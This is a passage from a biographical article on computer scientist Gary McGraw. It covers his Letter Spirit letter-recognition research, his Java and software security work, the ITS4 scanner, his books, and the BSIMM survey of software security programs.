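# Gary McGraw: from Douglas Hofstadter's laboratory to software security and machine learning security

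## Philosophy, Hofstadter's laboratory and the Letter Spirit program, to 1995

Gary McGraw is an American computer scientist who helped found the field of software security and now works on the security of machine learning. He earned a doctorate at Indiana University in 1995 and that fall joined Reliable Software Technologies, a Virginia startup that later became Cigital. He became its chief technology officer in 2001 and stayed until Synopsys, a California technology company, bought it in 2016. He left Synopsys in 2019 and has since run the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a nonprofit research group in Virginia that he co-founded. These dates come from McGraw's CV. Software security means designing and building software so that it keeps working correctly under attack, rather than protecting finished software with firewalls and similar products. Machine learning security has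 the same aim for systems that learn their behavior from data.

### From philosophy to Bloomington

McGraw's first degree was in philosophy, with a minor in mathematics and scientific computing, from the University of Virginia in 1988. The pragmatist philosopher Richard Rorty was teaching there in those years. In *Q&A*, an interview with Samarrai (2017) for the university's news service, McGraw traces his turn toward computer science to Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science. McGraw took Humphreys's course "Computers, Minds, and Brains" and recalls reworking it to include *The Mind's I*, an anthology edited by Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. (McGraw dates the anthology to 1985; it came out in 1981.) Hofstadter then accepted an invitation to speak at Virginia. McGraw also saw a run of Copycat, Melanie Mitchell's program for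 solving small analogy puzzles such as "If 'abc' changes to 'abd', what should 'ijk' change to?" He decided to do a doctorate with Hofstadter.

By the fall of 1988 McGraw was teaching programming courses at Indiana University in Bloomington, and in 1990 he joined Hofstadter's laboratory there, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition. His first paper, *Rapmaster Network*, was a 1990 technical report with Robert Montante and David Chalmers (now better known as a philosopher of consciousness). It explores how recurrent neural networks, which feed their earlier states back in as input, process patterns in time. His publication list, *Gary McGraw's pre-Cigital publications from CRCC/FARG*, also includes a 1993 paper with Lisa Meeden and Doug Blank in which a neural network learned by reinforcement to steer a robot vehicle. With Sushil Louis and Richard Wyckoff, McGraw worked on genetic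 algorithms, programs that breed solutions by combining and selecting candidates. These solutions are often hard to understand, so the three built a system that used the history of a run to reconstruct how a solution had come about.

McGraw worked at a research institute in Trento, Italy, from fall 1993 to fall 1994. The institute's address appears on his 1993 paper with Hofstadter on Letter Spirit. He received his doctorate in both computer science and cognitive science in 1995, with Hofstadter as his adviser.

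McGraw's thesis was probably titled *Letter Spirit (part one): Emergent High-Level Perception of Letters Using Fluid Concepts*. That title appears in his CV, his website's list of early papers, and a 1996 paper by McGraw and Hofstadter, but elsewhere the website has "Gridletters" instead of "Letters". McGraw and Hofstadter also wrote chapter 10 of Hofstadter's 1995 book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*. The website's list and the Virginia interview give the chapter number correctly, but the CV lists it as chapter 9.

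### Letter and spirit

McGraw's thesis was part of Letter Spirit, a project to build a program that would look at a few letters in some style and design the rest of the lowercase alphabet to match. In *Letter Spirit (part two)*, a later thesis that continued the work, Rehling (2001) dates the idea to 1979 and credits Hofstadter with the broad design. McGraw started the programming in the early 1990s.

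The name comes from a distinction that Hofstadter and McGraw (1993) treat as basic in *Letter Spirit*. The "a" in Baskerville, Palatino and Helvetica is the same letter, while the "a", "b" and "c" of Baskerville share a style, or spirit. A type designer has to serve both letter and spirit, but the two conflict. Rehling's example is Slash, an alphabet that puts the same forward-leaning diagonal into every letter, which makes its "n", "s", "u" and "w" harder to read.

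Hofstadter wanted to avoid the stroke widths, serifs and exact curves of real typefaces, so letters in Letter Spirit consist of straight segments on a grid of 21 points, three across and seven down. A segment joins a point to a nearest neighbor, which allows 14 horizontals, 18 verticals and 24 diagonals. Each of these 56 segments is either on or off, which gives about 72 quadrillion possible patterns. People have drawn hundreds of versions of each letter this way, and McGraw designed one complete alphabet, Weird Arrow. The grid is coarse so that designers, who can't adjust a curve slightly, have to make large decisions. Many of these decisions produce shapes at the edge of what still counts as an "a".

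The plan called for four modules. The Imaginer would manipulate the concepts behind letters, the Drafter would turn an idea into segments on the grid, the Examiner would identify the resulting letter, and the Adjudicator (the thesis calls it the Abstractor) would build a description of the style. Drawing and judging would then alternate until the alphabet had a consistent style. McGraw began with the Examiner. In a talk at the Krasnow Institute, a research center at George Mason University, he argued that a truly creative program must assess and adjust its own work in progress. Otherwise a person has to decide which outputs are good, and that person supplies most of the creativity.

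### How the role model reads a "b"

McGraw's Examiner, called the role model, rests on the hypothesis that people's concept of a letter consists of parts, called roles, and the relations between them. One common way to think of a "b" is as a post with a loop to its right. McGraw and Hofstadter (1996) explain in *Emergent Letter Perception* that a role is not a shape but something closer to an idea of how much a shape can vary and still be, for example, a post. The relations matter too, because a good post beside a good loop may still look more like "lo" than "b".

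Small procedures called codelets carry out the recognition, with no master routine directing them. There are sixteen types, and each codelet does very little. Codelets wait in a pool, and the program picks the next one at random, weighted by urgency. Urgency depends on how well the codelet's likely effect fits with what is already there, so promising lines of work go faster than poor ones without shutting them out. Copycat works the same way.

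A plain "b" of ten segments has a post of four in a line down the left side and a loop of six that run out from the post, down and back. The first codelets put "glue" on the joints between segments, usually more where two segments continue in a straight line than where they meet at an angle. The program then "shakes" the glued shape, breaking it at the weak joints, again with some randomness. The post tends to stay in one piece, but the loop has corners and may well break in the wrong place.

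Other codelets now label each piece with simple properties such as length, width, curviness and position, without yet using any knowledge of letters. The left-hand piece collects "left-side", "straight", "skinny" and "tall". Each label adds a little activation to the roles it is typical of, and these four together point to the left post found in "b", "h", "k" and sometimes "l". A piece that activates no role strongly goes back to be glued and broken again, so a badly divided loop can be divided differently. A piece that nearly fits a role can take a segment or two from a neighbor, or give some away. From this stage on, the parts and the letter concepts shape each other.

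Filled roles then activate whole letters. The post and the loop each activate several letters, and "b" gets activation from both. The program next checks the relations between the roles and reduces the activation of any letter whose parts aren't arranged correctly. It chooses the letter with the most activation if the lead is clear, and rejects the shape as ambiguous if the lead is small. In borderline cases, chance decides whether it chooses the top letter or rejects the shape.

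The program returns the letter's name and its division into parts, with notes on how each part departs from the norm for its role. In a "t", for example, the crossbar may be too high or the stem bent over at the top. In this theory, these departures make up much of a letter's style, and the other modules would need them to draw a matching "f".

### The test against people

McGraw and Hofstadter compared the program with 35 people who had named grid letters, shown one at a time on a Macintosh screen, as quickly and accurately as they could. Of the collection's 544 letterforms, 388 were fairly normal and 156 ranged from somewhat stylized to completely eccentric.

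| Letterforms | People, % correct | Role model, % correct | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80.1 | 76.6 | 0.887 |
| Normal | 85.0 | 93.8 | 0.951 |
| Stylized | 65.4 | 51.4 | 0.727 |

The overall scores are close because two large differences partly cancel. The program beat people by almost nine points on normal letters but trailed them by fourteen on stylized ones, which were the project's focus. People worked fast and saw the letters against a visible grid that acted as noise, which may explain some of the program's lead on normal letters. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence that the program reads the way people do.

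The errors are better evidence. For each letterform, McGraw and Hofstadter recorded how often people gave each of the 26 possible answers, did the same for the program, and correlated the two tables. The correlation of 0.887 is high, but partly because the tables include correct answers and many answers that nobody would give, and any two competent readers will agree on most of those. The correlation is also lowest on the stylized letters. A comparison with other programs on the same letters would be stronger evidence, and McGraw and Hofstadter report that the role model's errors matched people's better than those of a simple neural network or a brute-force symbolic program.

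The overall correlation covers 10,764 table entries, which at 26 per letterform makes 414 letterforms, not 544. The missing 130 are all normal letters. Rehling's thesis describes a test set that leaves out some of the easiest letters because they had been used to train the programs that learn, which probably explains the difference. Rehling reports that people scored 80.1% on that reduced set, the same as the 1996 figure, and 84.0% on the full set. The 1996 accuracy scores therefore almost certainly cover only the 414 letterforms too. In Rehling's results for the full set, McGraw's program scored 82.4% overall and 95.5% on normal letters, where people scored 90.1%, so the pattern still holds.

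A separate experiment tested the role hypothesis without the program. People looked at letters divided in two ways, one following the roles and one following general rules of visual grouping that the psychologist Stephen Palmer had proposed. They preferred the role-based parts, but the preference disappeared when the experimenters flipped and inverted the shapes so that they were no longer letters. This is fairly good evidence that knowledge of letters affects how people divide them up, and in some ways it's more persuasive than the correlations.

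### Dumrec and Netrec

McGraw also built alternatives to the role model. Dumrec stored a list of properties for each letter in a training set: which segments were on, how many angles and closed shapes there were, where the tips lay, and which part of the grid held the most ink. To identify a new letter, it computed the same properties and chose the best match, using weights its programmers set by hand. Netrec was a neural network with an input for each of the 56 segments, an output for each of the 26 letters and a hidden layer between them. It learned from examples by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's connections to reduce its errors.

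In *Recognition of Gridletters*, McGraw and Drasin tested Dumrec and Netrec in 1993 on letters new to both programs. According to a later summary by Prasangsit (1999), Dumrec got 74.3% right and Netrec 70.45%. A third program, FnetRec, added small networks trained to detect features such as height and the number of tips. It reached 72.84%, less than McGraw and Drasin had expected. Dumrec missed every "o" in the test, probably because of a badly set weight for closed shapes, while the networks repeatedly mistook "h" for "b" or "k".

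These scores come from an earlier test and can't be compared directly with the role model's. Rehling reports a score that is probably comparable, for Netrec+, a network trained on a large number of grid letters. It scored 79.2% on the reduced test set, where people scored 80.1%. The arithmetic suggests that the role model's 76.6% from 1996 belongs to the same set. If so, a simple network was slightly more accurate than the role model.

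The case for the role model has to rest on something other than accuracy, and McGraw mostly argued it that way. *Letter Spirit (part one)* (McGraw, 1995) reports that the mistakes of Dumrec and Netrec look like those of systems that match templates or low-level features, whereas the role model's look more like people's. A network like Netrec also returns only a letter's name, with no information about parts for a designer to work from. McGraw and Drasin went further and argued that neural networks would be unable to design typefaces until they could handle analogy. They were judging the small networks of the early 1990s, and their evidence for this broader claim was thin, consisting mainly of one failed attempt by another group to do the whole of Letter Spirit with a simple network.

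### What the thesis left undone

McGraw's program never designed a letter, and the preface to his thesis describes Letter Spirit as "still very far from being able to create any". Its ability to recognize letters was also limited. In a test on 88 versions of "a", with at least ten runs on each, the program recognized some every time and others never. Most of those it never recognized were so strange that the failure was understandable, but McGraw and Hofstadter admit that a few of the failures were disappointing.

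McGraw left for Reliable Software Technologies in the fall of 1995, and John Rehling, a fellow student who had worked on the experiments with people, continued the project. Rehling's program was the first mostly complete version of Letter Spirit, according to the project's page at the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition. It had a Drafter, an Adjudicator and a revised Examiner, but no Imaginer. The program started with zero to 25 letters, drew candidates for the rest, checked whether each was recognizable as its letter and fit the style, and tried again where the ratings were poor.

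Rehling's changes to the Examiner raised its accuracy on the full set from 82.4% to 93.5% and cut the average run from 1,389 codelets to 408. It ran faster partly because it now made a quick first guess from the shape's overall look before dividing it into roles. Accuracy still varied widely by alphabet. The revised Examiner identified every letter of Standard Square correctly on every run and was right on 87.7% of runs with McGraw's Weird Arrow, but it recognized none of the letters in Three-D, which look like solid blocks seen at an angle.

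## Java, code scanning and the books on secure software, 1995–2008

### Reliable Software Technologies

Jeffery Payne and Jeffrey Voas founded Reliable Software Technologies in 1992. According to eWeek, they had met as computer science graduate students at the College of William and Mary, and Payne saw a business opportunity in 1990 while Voas was finishing a thesis on making software more reliable. Payne led the company for 16 years, according to his profile at Coveros, the firm he has run since. In its early years the company was mainly a research laboratory, and McGraw was one of its first few employees.

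McGraw dates the company's change of name to Cigital to 1999 in Computerworld's *Quality software means more secure software* (2004), but 2000 is more likely. His colleague John Viega was still using the old company's address in February 2000, and the new name appears in a software notice from that October. McGraw became vice president for corporate technology in 1998 and chief technology officer in 2001. By then Cigital was selling advice on the risks of software failure. Insurance Journal (2001) reported an alliance with Counterpane, which monitored customers' networks for attacks and had McGraw on its advisory board.

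In *Security Expert Gary McGraw on Black Hats, the U.S. Government* (Fogie and McGraw, 2004), McGraw recalls that the company hired him to work on fault injection for computer security. Fault injection means deliberately damaging a program while it runs. A tester decides which outcomes would be unacceptable, such as an outsider reading a password file, then changes a value in the program's memory during a run. If an unacceptable outcome follows, that part of the program needs protection. The method can expose a weak spot before anyone has found a mistake there, but an attacker may have no way to cause the same damage from outside. McGraw and Voas wrote a book on the technique, *Software Fault Injection* (1997).

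Government grants paid for much of this research. McGraw's CV lists seven, and he was principal investigator on two. One, from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), funded a tool to detect unknown corruptions in running systems. The other, from the National Science Foundation, funded research on generating test data with genetic algorithms, which he had worked on at Indiana. The rest covered subjects including the security of off-the-shelf applications and of components for electronic commerce.

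### What went wrong with Java

Sun Microsystems released a test version of its programming language Java in 1995, and McGraw downloaded it at once. Web pages could send small Java programs called applets to a visitor's browser, which ran them automatically. Sun promised that running strangers' code this way would be safe. A verifier checked each applet before it ran, and a security manager blocked dangerous operations such as reading the user's files.

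The verifier's main job was to enforce type safety, which means that a program can use each object only in the ways its type allows. If an applet could make Java treat an object as the wrong type, it might reach off-limits data, including the data Java used to enforce its rules. Many of the serious attacks of the mid-1990s exploited type-safety problems.

In March 1996, David Hopwood of Oxford University found a different kind of attack, called Slash and Burn, which McGraw explains in First Monday's *FM Interviews*. Netscape's browser partly trusted Java code from the user's own disk, where it also kept a cache of downloaded files. A hostile applet could download a second piece of code disguised as a picture or sound and wait for the browser to save it. A programming mistake then let the applet load that code from the cache as trusted code, which gave the attacker full access to the machine.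 Netscape fixed the problem in its next version, which also stopped trusting code merely because it was on the disk.

McGraw met Ed Felten of Princeton University and his doctoral students Dan Wallach and Drew Dean at a 1996 security conference, where they were presenting a paper on this kind of code. McGraw and Felten then wrote *Java Security*, which came out that August. They criticized Java for keeping no record of which applets had run or what they had done, so a victim might know who was responsible but be unable to prove it. A second edition, *Securing Java*, followed around the end of 1998.

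Afterward McGraw wondered why engineers as good as Guy Steele and James Gosling, two of Java's designers, had found it so hard to make the language secure. He concluded that people who build software had almost nothing to read about security, because most of the advice was for people who run networks. That may be part of the explanation, but he had suggested another in the First Monday interview: companies released software on very short schedules and left users to find the mistakes.

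### ITS4

In *ITS4 software security scanner*, Viega (2000) announced a free tool that searched C and C++ programs for possible security problems. C lets a program write to memory without checking that the data fits. If a program sets aside space for 16 characters and copies in 50, the rest spill into neighboring memory, which is called a buffer overflow. An attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully can sometimes make the computer run the attacker's instructions.

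ITS4 broke source code into tokens, such as names and punctuation, and compared the names with a database of risky functions. Viega described it as automating the text searches that security reviewers did by hand. According to *ITS4*, a short independent description from UC Davis, the tool didn't build a parse tree, which compilers use to represent a program's structure. Skipping that step made it fast. When ITS4 found a risky call, it examined the call a little further to decide how dangerous it was and whether to report it.

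The weakness of this approach shows up in a harmless piece of C:

```
char buf[16];
if (strlen(name) < sizeof(buf))
    strcpy(buf, name);
```

The function `strcpy` copies text without checking its length, so it's on the list of risky functions. Here the line above already checks that the name fits, but a scanner that looks only at the call misses that check and raises a false alarm. Without the check, the same warning might point to a serious hole, so a person has to read the code to tell whether the warning is right.

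Version 1.1, announced in LWN's *ITS4 version 1.1 released* (2000), stopped flagging variables just because they had the same name as a risky function. This removed one source of false alarms but created a slight chance of missing a real problem.

Viega, J.T. Bloch, Tadayoshi Kohno and McGraw described ITS4 in a paper that won the best paper award at a computer security conference in December 2000. When people on a security mailing list criticized the tool two years later, Epstein (2002), in *RE: ITS4 from Cigital flawed*, recommended the paper as a source of more relevant technical criticism. In an article that Black Duck, a software security company, has republished, McGraw and Brian Chess also call ITS4 "extremely simple" and write that much better approaches exist.

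In InformIT's *A Software Security Case Study*, McGraw traces the earliest technology of Fortify Software, which sold code-scanning tools, to Cigital's research in the late 1990s and a federal grant. He chaired Fortify's technical advisory board from 2004 to 2010, so he had a business connection to the tools he was recommending.

### The case against "penetrate and patch"

Viega and McGraw published *Building Secure Software* in 2001 for people who design and write programs, whom McGraw thought others had neglected. The book opposed "penetrate and patch", in which a company releases a product, waits for someone to break into it and then issues a patch. McGraw had been criticizing this practice since at least 1997. He argued that the same kinds of mistakes kept coming back and that many users never installed the patches. Patches could also help attackers, who compared the patched program with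 the old one to find the hole.

McGraw sets out the alternative in his 2004 article *Software Security*. Firewalls and similar products came from the people who run computer systems, who try to shield the software because they can't rewrite it. Developers can remove the weakness. They tend to think of security as a set of features, such as encryption, but an attacker is more likely to get in through an ordinary part of the program, such as its connection to a database. McGraw therefore calls security an emergent property of the whole system. He had also used the word "emergent" in his thesis, to describe how his program recognized letters.

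Greg Hoglund, a security programmer who had co-founded a company selling security tools, debated McGraw in the magazine *IEEE Software*. Hoglund (2002) argued that careful coding would never remove every bug and that protective tools were the most effective defense available at the time. This is a good argument for keeping the tools, especially for companies that depend on software they didn't write. It doesn't show that developers should put less effort into security. McGraw accepted in 2004 that both kinds of work were necessary in the short run.

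*Building Secure Software* was certainly among the first books on software security, and it may have been the first general one written mainly for developers. McGraw has often called it the first in the world, including on his website's *Software Security* page, which dates it to 2000, but that claim is too strong. His own 2004 article refers to the "first books" on the subject, in the plural, and dates them to 2001. Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering*, which has a wider scope, also came out in 2001, and *Writing Secure Code*, by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc of Microsoft, was already in its second edition in 2002. The bibliography *Source Code Analysis Tools* lists a 1994 text from AT&T Research on writing more secure software, though that may not have been a book.

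### Bugs and flaws

McGraw divides security problems in software into bugs, which are mistakes in the code, and flaws, which are mistakes in the design. The Slash and Burn attack used both. The mistake that let an applet load a file from the cache was a bug, and the decision to trust code because it was on the disk was a flaw.

*Architectural Risk Analysis*, a chapter of McGraw's book *Software Security* (2006), gives a clearer example of a flaw. Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University and his students studied a voting machine made by Diebold. Each voter inserted a smart card, and after the vote the machine sent the card a command to cancel itself. An attacker could program a card to ignore that command and vote repeatedly. The attack would work even if the machine's code did exactly what its designers intended, because the design relied on a card that the voter controlled.

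Scanning tools are good at finding bugs, but finding flaws takes people who understand the design. McGraw thought the industry was paying too much attention to bugs. In *How Flawed Is Microsoft?* (McGraw, 2006), he calls an approach that deals only with bugs "fundamentally flawed". By his account, Microsoft had spent at least $500 million on software security by 2004 and had begun to get rid of buffer overflows, but it still needed to work on its designs.

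McGraw often says that about half of all security problems are flaws. The chapter gives no source for this figure, and Cigital sold design reviews, so the figure is best treated as a rule of thumb. He also cites a study by the software engineer Barry Boehm in which about half of software problems began in the requirements, at least a quarter in the design and only a few in the coding. If security problems followed the same pattern, bugs would make up much less than half. The distinction is useful even without an exact figure, because a perfect code scanner would still have missed the flaw in the voting card.

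### The touchpoints

In 2004 McGraw began editing "Building Security In", a department of the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*. His CV lists twelve articles up to early 2006, all but the first co-written. Many explain a single activity, such as penetration testing or static analysis. McGraw's *Software Security* (2006) brings these activities together as seven "touchpoints" and makes them one of the field's three pillars, along with risk management and knowledge. A company can add the touchpoints to its existing development process because each applies to something most projects already produce, such as code, a design or test results.

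McGraw ranks them by effectiveness and importance in Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine:

1. Code review: reviewers look for bugs in the source code, usually with a scanning tool.
2. Architectural risk analysis: analysts look for flaws in the design and rank them.
3. Penetration testing: testers attack the working software in its real environment, preferably guided by the design analysis.
4. Risk-based security testing: testers check that the security features work and also try known kinds of attack.
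5. Abuse cases: the team describes how the system should behave under attack, including what it must protect, from whom and for how long.
6. Security requirements: the team writes down what security the system needs.
7. Security operations: staff watch for attacks on the running system and tell the developers what they learn.

He adds outside review as a bonus, since the people who designed a system are often poorly placed to question it.

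McGraw ranks code review first, even though he thinks flaws are as common as bugs, partly because every project has code and tools can do some of the work. He has less confidence in standard penetration tests. A company that fails one is in serious trouble, but passing reveals little because the test may have missed the parts that matter. The ranking reflects his experience as a consultant, and he gives no data comparing the seven practices.

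Abuse cases address a problem that Hope, McGraw and Antón (2004), in *Misuse and Abuse Cases*, see throughout software development, where people think about what a product will do for its customers and forget how someone might abuse it. Good security can also make a product harder to use. In their example, secretaries in doctors' offices need a simple medical system, but privacy laws push designers toward stricter controls.

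The touchpoints also require cooperation between groups that seldom met. Van Wyk and McGraw (2005) write in *Bridging the Gap between Software Development and Information Security* that software developers in large companies had traditionally been about as far from the security staff as from human resources. McGraw and four co-authors later wrote a book for the managers between these two groups, *Software Security Engineering: A Guide for Project Managers* (2008).

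### Architectural risk analysis

The second touchpoint is the one McGraw later applied to machine learning. It starts with a one-page overview of the system's main components and the connections between them. This overview can be hard to produce. At a Texas company with an online trading system and about a hundred employees, only one person knew how all the parts worked, and McGraw's team spent most of its first week interviewing that person.

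Even a simple diagram can expose a problem. In a typical online ordering system, a customer's password travels over an encrypted connection to a web server, which passes it to an application server. The diagram shows that the encryption ends at the web server, so anyone who can intercept traffic on the company's network may be able to read the password. The analysts then examine the system in three ways.

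In attack resistance analysis, they check whether each known attack would work. They might use STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. This step is poor at finding new problems but finds familiar ones, such as a website that identifies users by a hidden value those users can easily change.

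In ambiguity analysis, at least two analysts look for security risks by studying a system separately and then explaining to each other how they think it works. McGraw's team came upon the method in 1998 while examining an early version of Java Card, a form of Java for smart cards, for Visa. None of the standard attacks seemed to apply, but when the analysts described the system to one another, they found that they disagreed about how it worked, and these disagreements led them to security risks. McGraw credits the method with finding a flaw in how programs on a card shared functions. If program A shared a function with program B, B could make it available to everyone without A's permission.

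Weakness analysis covers the outside software that a system depends on. The analysts list what the system assumes about each outside component and ask what happens if an assumption is wrong. For example, when researchers found that Java's system for calling programs on other computers granted access it should have refused, every product that relied on that system was open to the same attack.

The analysts finally rank the risks by multiplying probability by impact. One traditional formula multiplies the cost of a single incident by the number expected each year, so a fault that costs $150 each time and occurs 100 times a year costs $15,000 a year. McGraw considers this a rough guide at best, because nobody knows the probabilities well and a designer can't learn from the total what to change. He prefers to rate probability as high, medium or low. In the final report, the analysts explain what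 each risk would mean for the business and recommend ways to reduce it.

McGraw developed this process because most design reviews depended on who carried them out, which made their results hard to compare. His method only partly solves that problem. He admits that ambiguity analysis works best with very experienced people, who learn it by apprenticeship, and he reports no test of whether two teams would find the same flaws. He also acknowledges that secure components can be combined into an insecure system.

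McGraw thought Microsoft's similar process was sound but objected to its name, "threat modeling". He used "threat" to mean a person or group that might attack, and called the process risk analysis.

### Books about attacks

McGraw wrote *Exploiting Software* (2004) with Hoglund, his opponent in the 2002 debate. Hoglund had taught himself to program and had written the first rootkit for Windows NT, a program that hides an intruder's control of a computer. They collected real attacks and sorted them into 48 attack patterns, general descriptions of methods that can work against many programs. They also included a chapter on working out how a program functions without its source code. McGraw called this the "black hat" book, after the slang term for malicious hackers, and *Building Secure Software* its "white hat" partner.

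*Exploiting Software* can help attackers. Seth Fogie pointed out that it discussed specific products and that readers could use many of its ideas illegally, and asked McGraw whether he worried about having to defend himself in court. McGraw answered, "Nope." He gives a fuller reply in LinuxSecurity's *An Interview with Gary McGraw, Co-author of Exploiting Software*. He argues that attackers already understand software and know which mistakes to look for, that most defenders don't, and that nobody can build a secure system without knowing how others will attack it.

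This argument is convincing for general methods, which skilled attackers already know and developers need to learn. It's less convincing for detailed examples involving products still in use, or when the readers are beginners, who could learn to attack from the same pages. McGraw offers no evidence about who benefited from the book.

He and Hoglund returned to the subject in *Exploiting Online Games* (2007), part of a software security series that McGraw edited for Addison-Wesley. An online game runs partly on the company's servers and partly on players' computers, and players can cheat by altering the part they control. Game designers, like the designers of the voting machine, therefore can't trust equipment in the hands of someone with a reason to tamper with it.

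## The BSIMM survey, the Silver Bullet podcast and the sale of Cigital, 2006–2019

McGraw had ranked his seven touchpoints from experience, without data on what companies were doing. In the fall of 2008 he began collecting that data with Sammy Migues, a colleague at Cigital, and Brian Chess, Fortify's chief scientist. They called the result the Building Security In Maturity Model, or BSIMM (pronounced "bee simm"). A maturity model grades how well developed an organization's practices are. This one covers everything a company does to make its software secure, from training developers to fixing bugs that turn up after release. The first edition came out in March 2009, and McGraw co-wrote every edition up to the ninth, in October 2018.

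### From an interview to a scorecard

The three authors first used their own knowledge to draw up a framework of twelve practices, such as training, code review and penetration testing. They then interviewed nine executives who ran software security programs, listed what each program did and sorted the lists into 110 activities. Cigital (2009) describes the nine programs as a selection from 35 known large ones. The nine included those at Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Wells Fargo.

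In Sobel and McGraw (2010), an interview for the magazine *Computer*, McGraw says the conversations last two or three hours and the interviewers don't read out the list of activities. They might remark that a company has 9,000 developers, ask how it gets them to understand security, and wait to hear whether training comes up. McGraw distrusts self-assessment because most people see themselves favorably. Outside interviewers reduce that bias but can't remove it, since they still depend on what the company's own people tell them.

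The interviewers record each activity as present or absent, and a company's score is the number present. The BSIMM report publishes the totals but keeps individual scorecards confidential.

| Edition | Companies | Activities | Developers at those companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSIMM1 (2009) | 9 | 110 | 67,950 |
| BSIMM2 (2010) | 30 | 109 | 141,175 |
| BSIMM8 (2017) | 109 | 113 | 290,582 |
| BSIMM9 (2018) | 120 | 116 | 415,598 |

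Each activity has a level from 1 to 3. In *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM) Version 9*, McGraw, Migues and Jacob West, who had by then replaced Chess, describe level 1 as straightforward and level 3 as "rocket science". They add that the levels hold up statistically, because companies do level 1 activities most often and level 3 activities least. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because between editions the authors moved activities from one level to another partly according to how many companies did them. Rare activities therefore tended to end up at level 3, and an activity's high level doesn't mean it is more useful.

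The ninth edition includes a scorecard for an invented company, FakeFirm. These are its results for code review:

| Activity | Level | Companies, of 120 | FakeFirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security group reviews code as needed | 1 | 82 | Yes |
| Automated tools alongside manual review | 1 | 76 | Yes |
| Mandatory review for all projects | 1 | 40 | No |
| Central reporting of results to guide training | 1 | 44 | Yes |
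| Mentors for people using the tools | 2 | 28 | No |
| Tools with rules tailored to the company | 2 | 20 | No |
| A list of the most important bugs | 2 | 25 | No |
| A "factory" combining several kinds of analysis | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Removal of specific bugs from all the company's code | 3 | 1 | No |
| Automatic detection of malicious code | 3 | 4 | No |
| Enforcement of coding standards | 3 | 3 | No |

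FakeFirm does four of the eleven activities here and 37 of the 116 overall, slightly more than the average of 34. It can also compare itself with other companies on a chart that shows the highest level reached in each practice. FakeFirm gets the top score, 3, for code review because of its factory, although it does nothing at level 2. A company that did all seven activities at levels 1 and 2 would get only a 2. McGraw and colleagues call the chart "low-resolution", and the number of activities is a better guide.

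The full scorecard also shows that FakeFirm hasn't identified its legal obligations for handling personal information, which 101 of the 120 companies had done, and doesn't report bugs found in running software back to developers, which 102 did. The authors suggest that FakeFirm consider whether it needs these activities. They don't expect any company to do all 116, and the highest score in the survey was 79.

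### Common practice and good practice

The most common activity in 2018 was hiring outside penetration testers, which 105 companies did. Only 40 made code review mandatory for all projects, and only 33 reviewed the design of high-risk applications. McGraw ranks code review and design analysis above penetration testing. He may have the order wrong, or companies may start with whatever is easiest to buy. The survey doesn't measure how secure the companies' software is, so readers can't tell from it whether either explanation is right.

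In a 2010 interview, Ann Sobel asked McGraw whether he would ever judge which activities were good. He replied that he had no direct way to measure how effective any of them was, or to tell a company how much to spend on one rather than another. He called the survey a "second-order metric", meaning that it measures the work that goes into software because nobody can measure the software's security. He believed this work led to better software but offered no data to show it.

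This is a reasonable defense of a survey that only describes. McGraw likes to compare it to walking through several jungles and noting that monkeys eat bananas in each one, without telling them which bananas to eat. But earlier in the same interview he went beyond description, saying that the project had shown "what actually works in software security and what people should be doing." The ninth edition likewise recommends that companies look carefully at twelve common activities because "highly successful" programs do them. It has no independent test of success, so the advice mostly amounts to doing what other large companies do.

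The best evidence of progress comes from 42 companies that the interviewers assessed twice, on average 27 months apart. Scores rose at 34, stayed the same at three and fell at five. The average gain was 10.3 activities, or about 40%. The programs were probably growing, but these companies had chosen to be assessed again and had already seen the list of activities, so some may have added activities to fill gaps in their scorecards. A stronger test would check whether companies with higher scores went on to have fewer serious vulnerabilities.

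The choice of companies is another weakness. In 2010, 12 of the 30 came from financial services, where Cigital had most of its customers. McGraw said the mix was "probably more a reflection of who I know" than of the market. A larger sample doesn't correct for that bias. Visual Studio Magazine's *First Databased Security Maturity Model Released* (2009) quotes Migues as admitting that BSIMM's authors didn't know how the model applied to smaller companies. The magazine also reports that Steve Lipner of Microsoft saw BSIMM as something of a validation of Microsoft's process, because Microsoft already did nearly everything on the list. This was to be expected, since Microsoft was one of the nine companies the list came from.

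BSIMM's main rival is the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM) from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. SAMM also has three levels, but it openly prescribes what a company should do at each one, and the company chooses its targets according to its own risks. McGraw and colleagues object that such guidance rests on personal experience and opinion. That's a fair point, but there's no evidence that BSIMM is effective either. BSIMM suits a company that wants to know what its peers do, while SAMM is probably more helpful to a small company that needs a plan.

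McGraw also disagreed with Watts Humphrey, a pioneer of measuring how organizations develop software. By McGraw's account, Humphrey regarded security as part of reliability, so a company that got its requirements right would get security too. McGraw thought this ignored the attacker, who deliberately looks for failures.

BSIMM had commercial uses from the start. Fortify and Cigital announced it jointly in Dark Reading's *Fortify, Cigital Release Software Security Program Benchmarks* (2009), and both had something to sell to customers who compared themselves with Google and found gaps. The document was free for anyone to use or adapt. McGraw hoped that companies would demand a minimum score from their suppliers. In an announcement from Synopsys (2018), which by then owned Cigital, he called BSIMM "a de facto standard".

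### BSIMM since 2018

McGraw writes in *BSIMM* that the ninth edition was the last he was directly involved in. Synopsys sold its software security business in 2024, and the business, now called Black Duck, publishes the survey. The sixteenth edition, from early 2026, covers 111 organizations with about 223,700 developers, making it smaller than the 2018 edition.

Black Duck (2026) reports that AI has become the biggest influence on security priorities for the first time. The number of teams that rank risks to decide where code written by large language models is safe to use rose by 12%, and 10% more teams write custom rules to catch mistakes typical of such code. Nearly 30% more organizations produce a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. McGraw and colleagues added a related activity to the survey in 2018, when no surveyed organization did it.

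The sixteenth edition is also the first to leave the framework unchanged. Black Duck takes this as a sign that the field has matured. It could equally mean that the framework has been slow to include new kinds of work, given how much Black Duck says AI has changed the field.

### Silver Bullet

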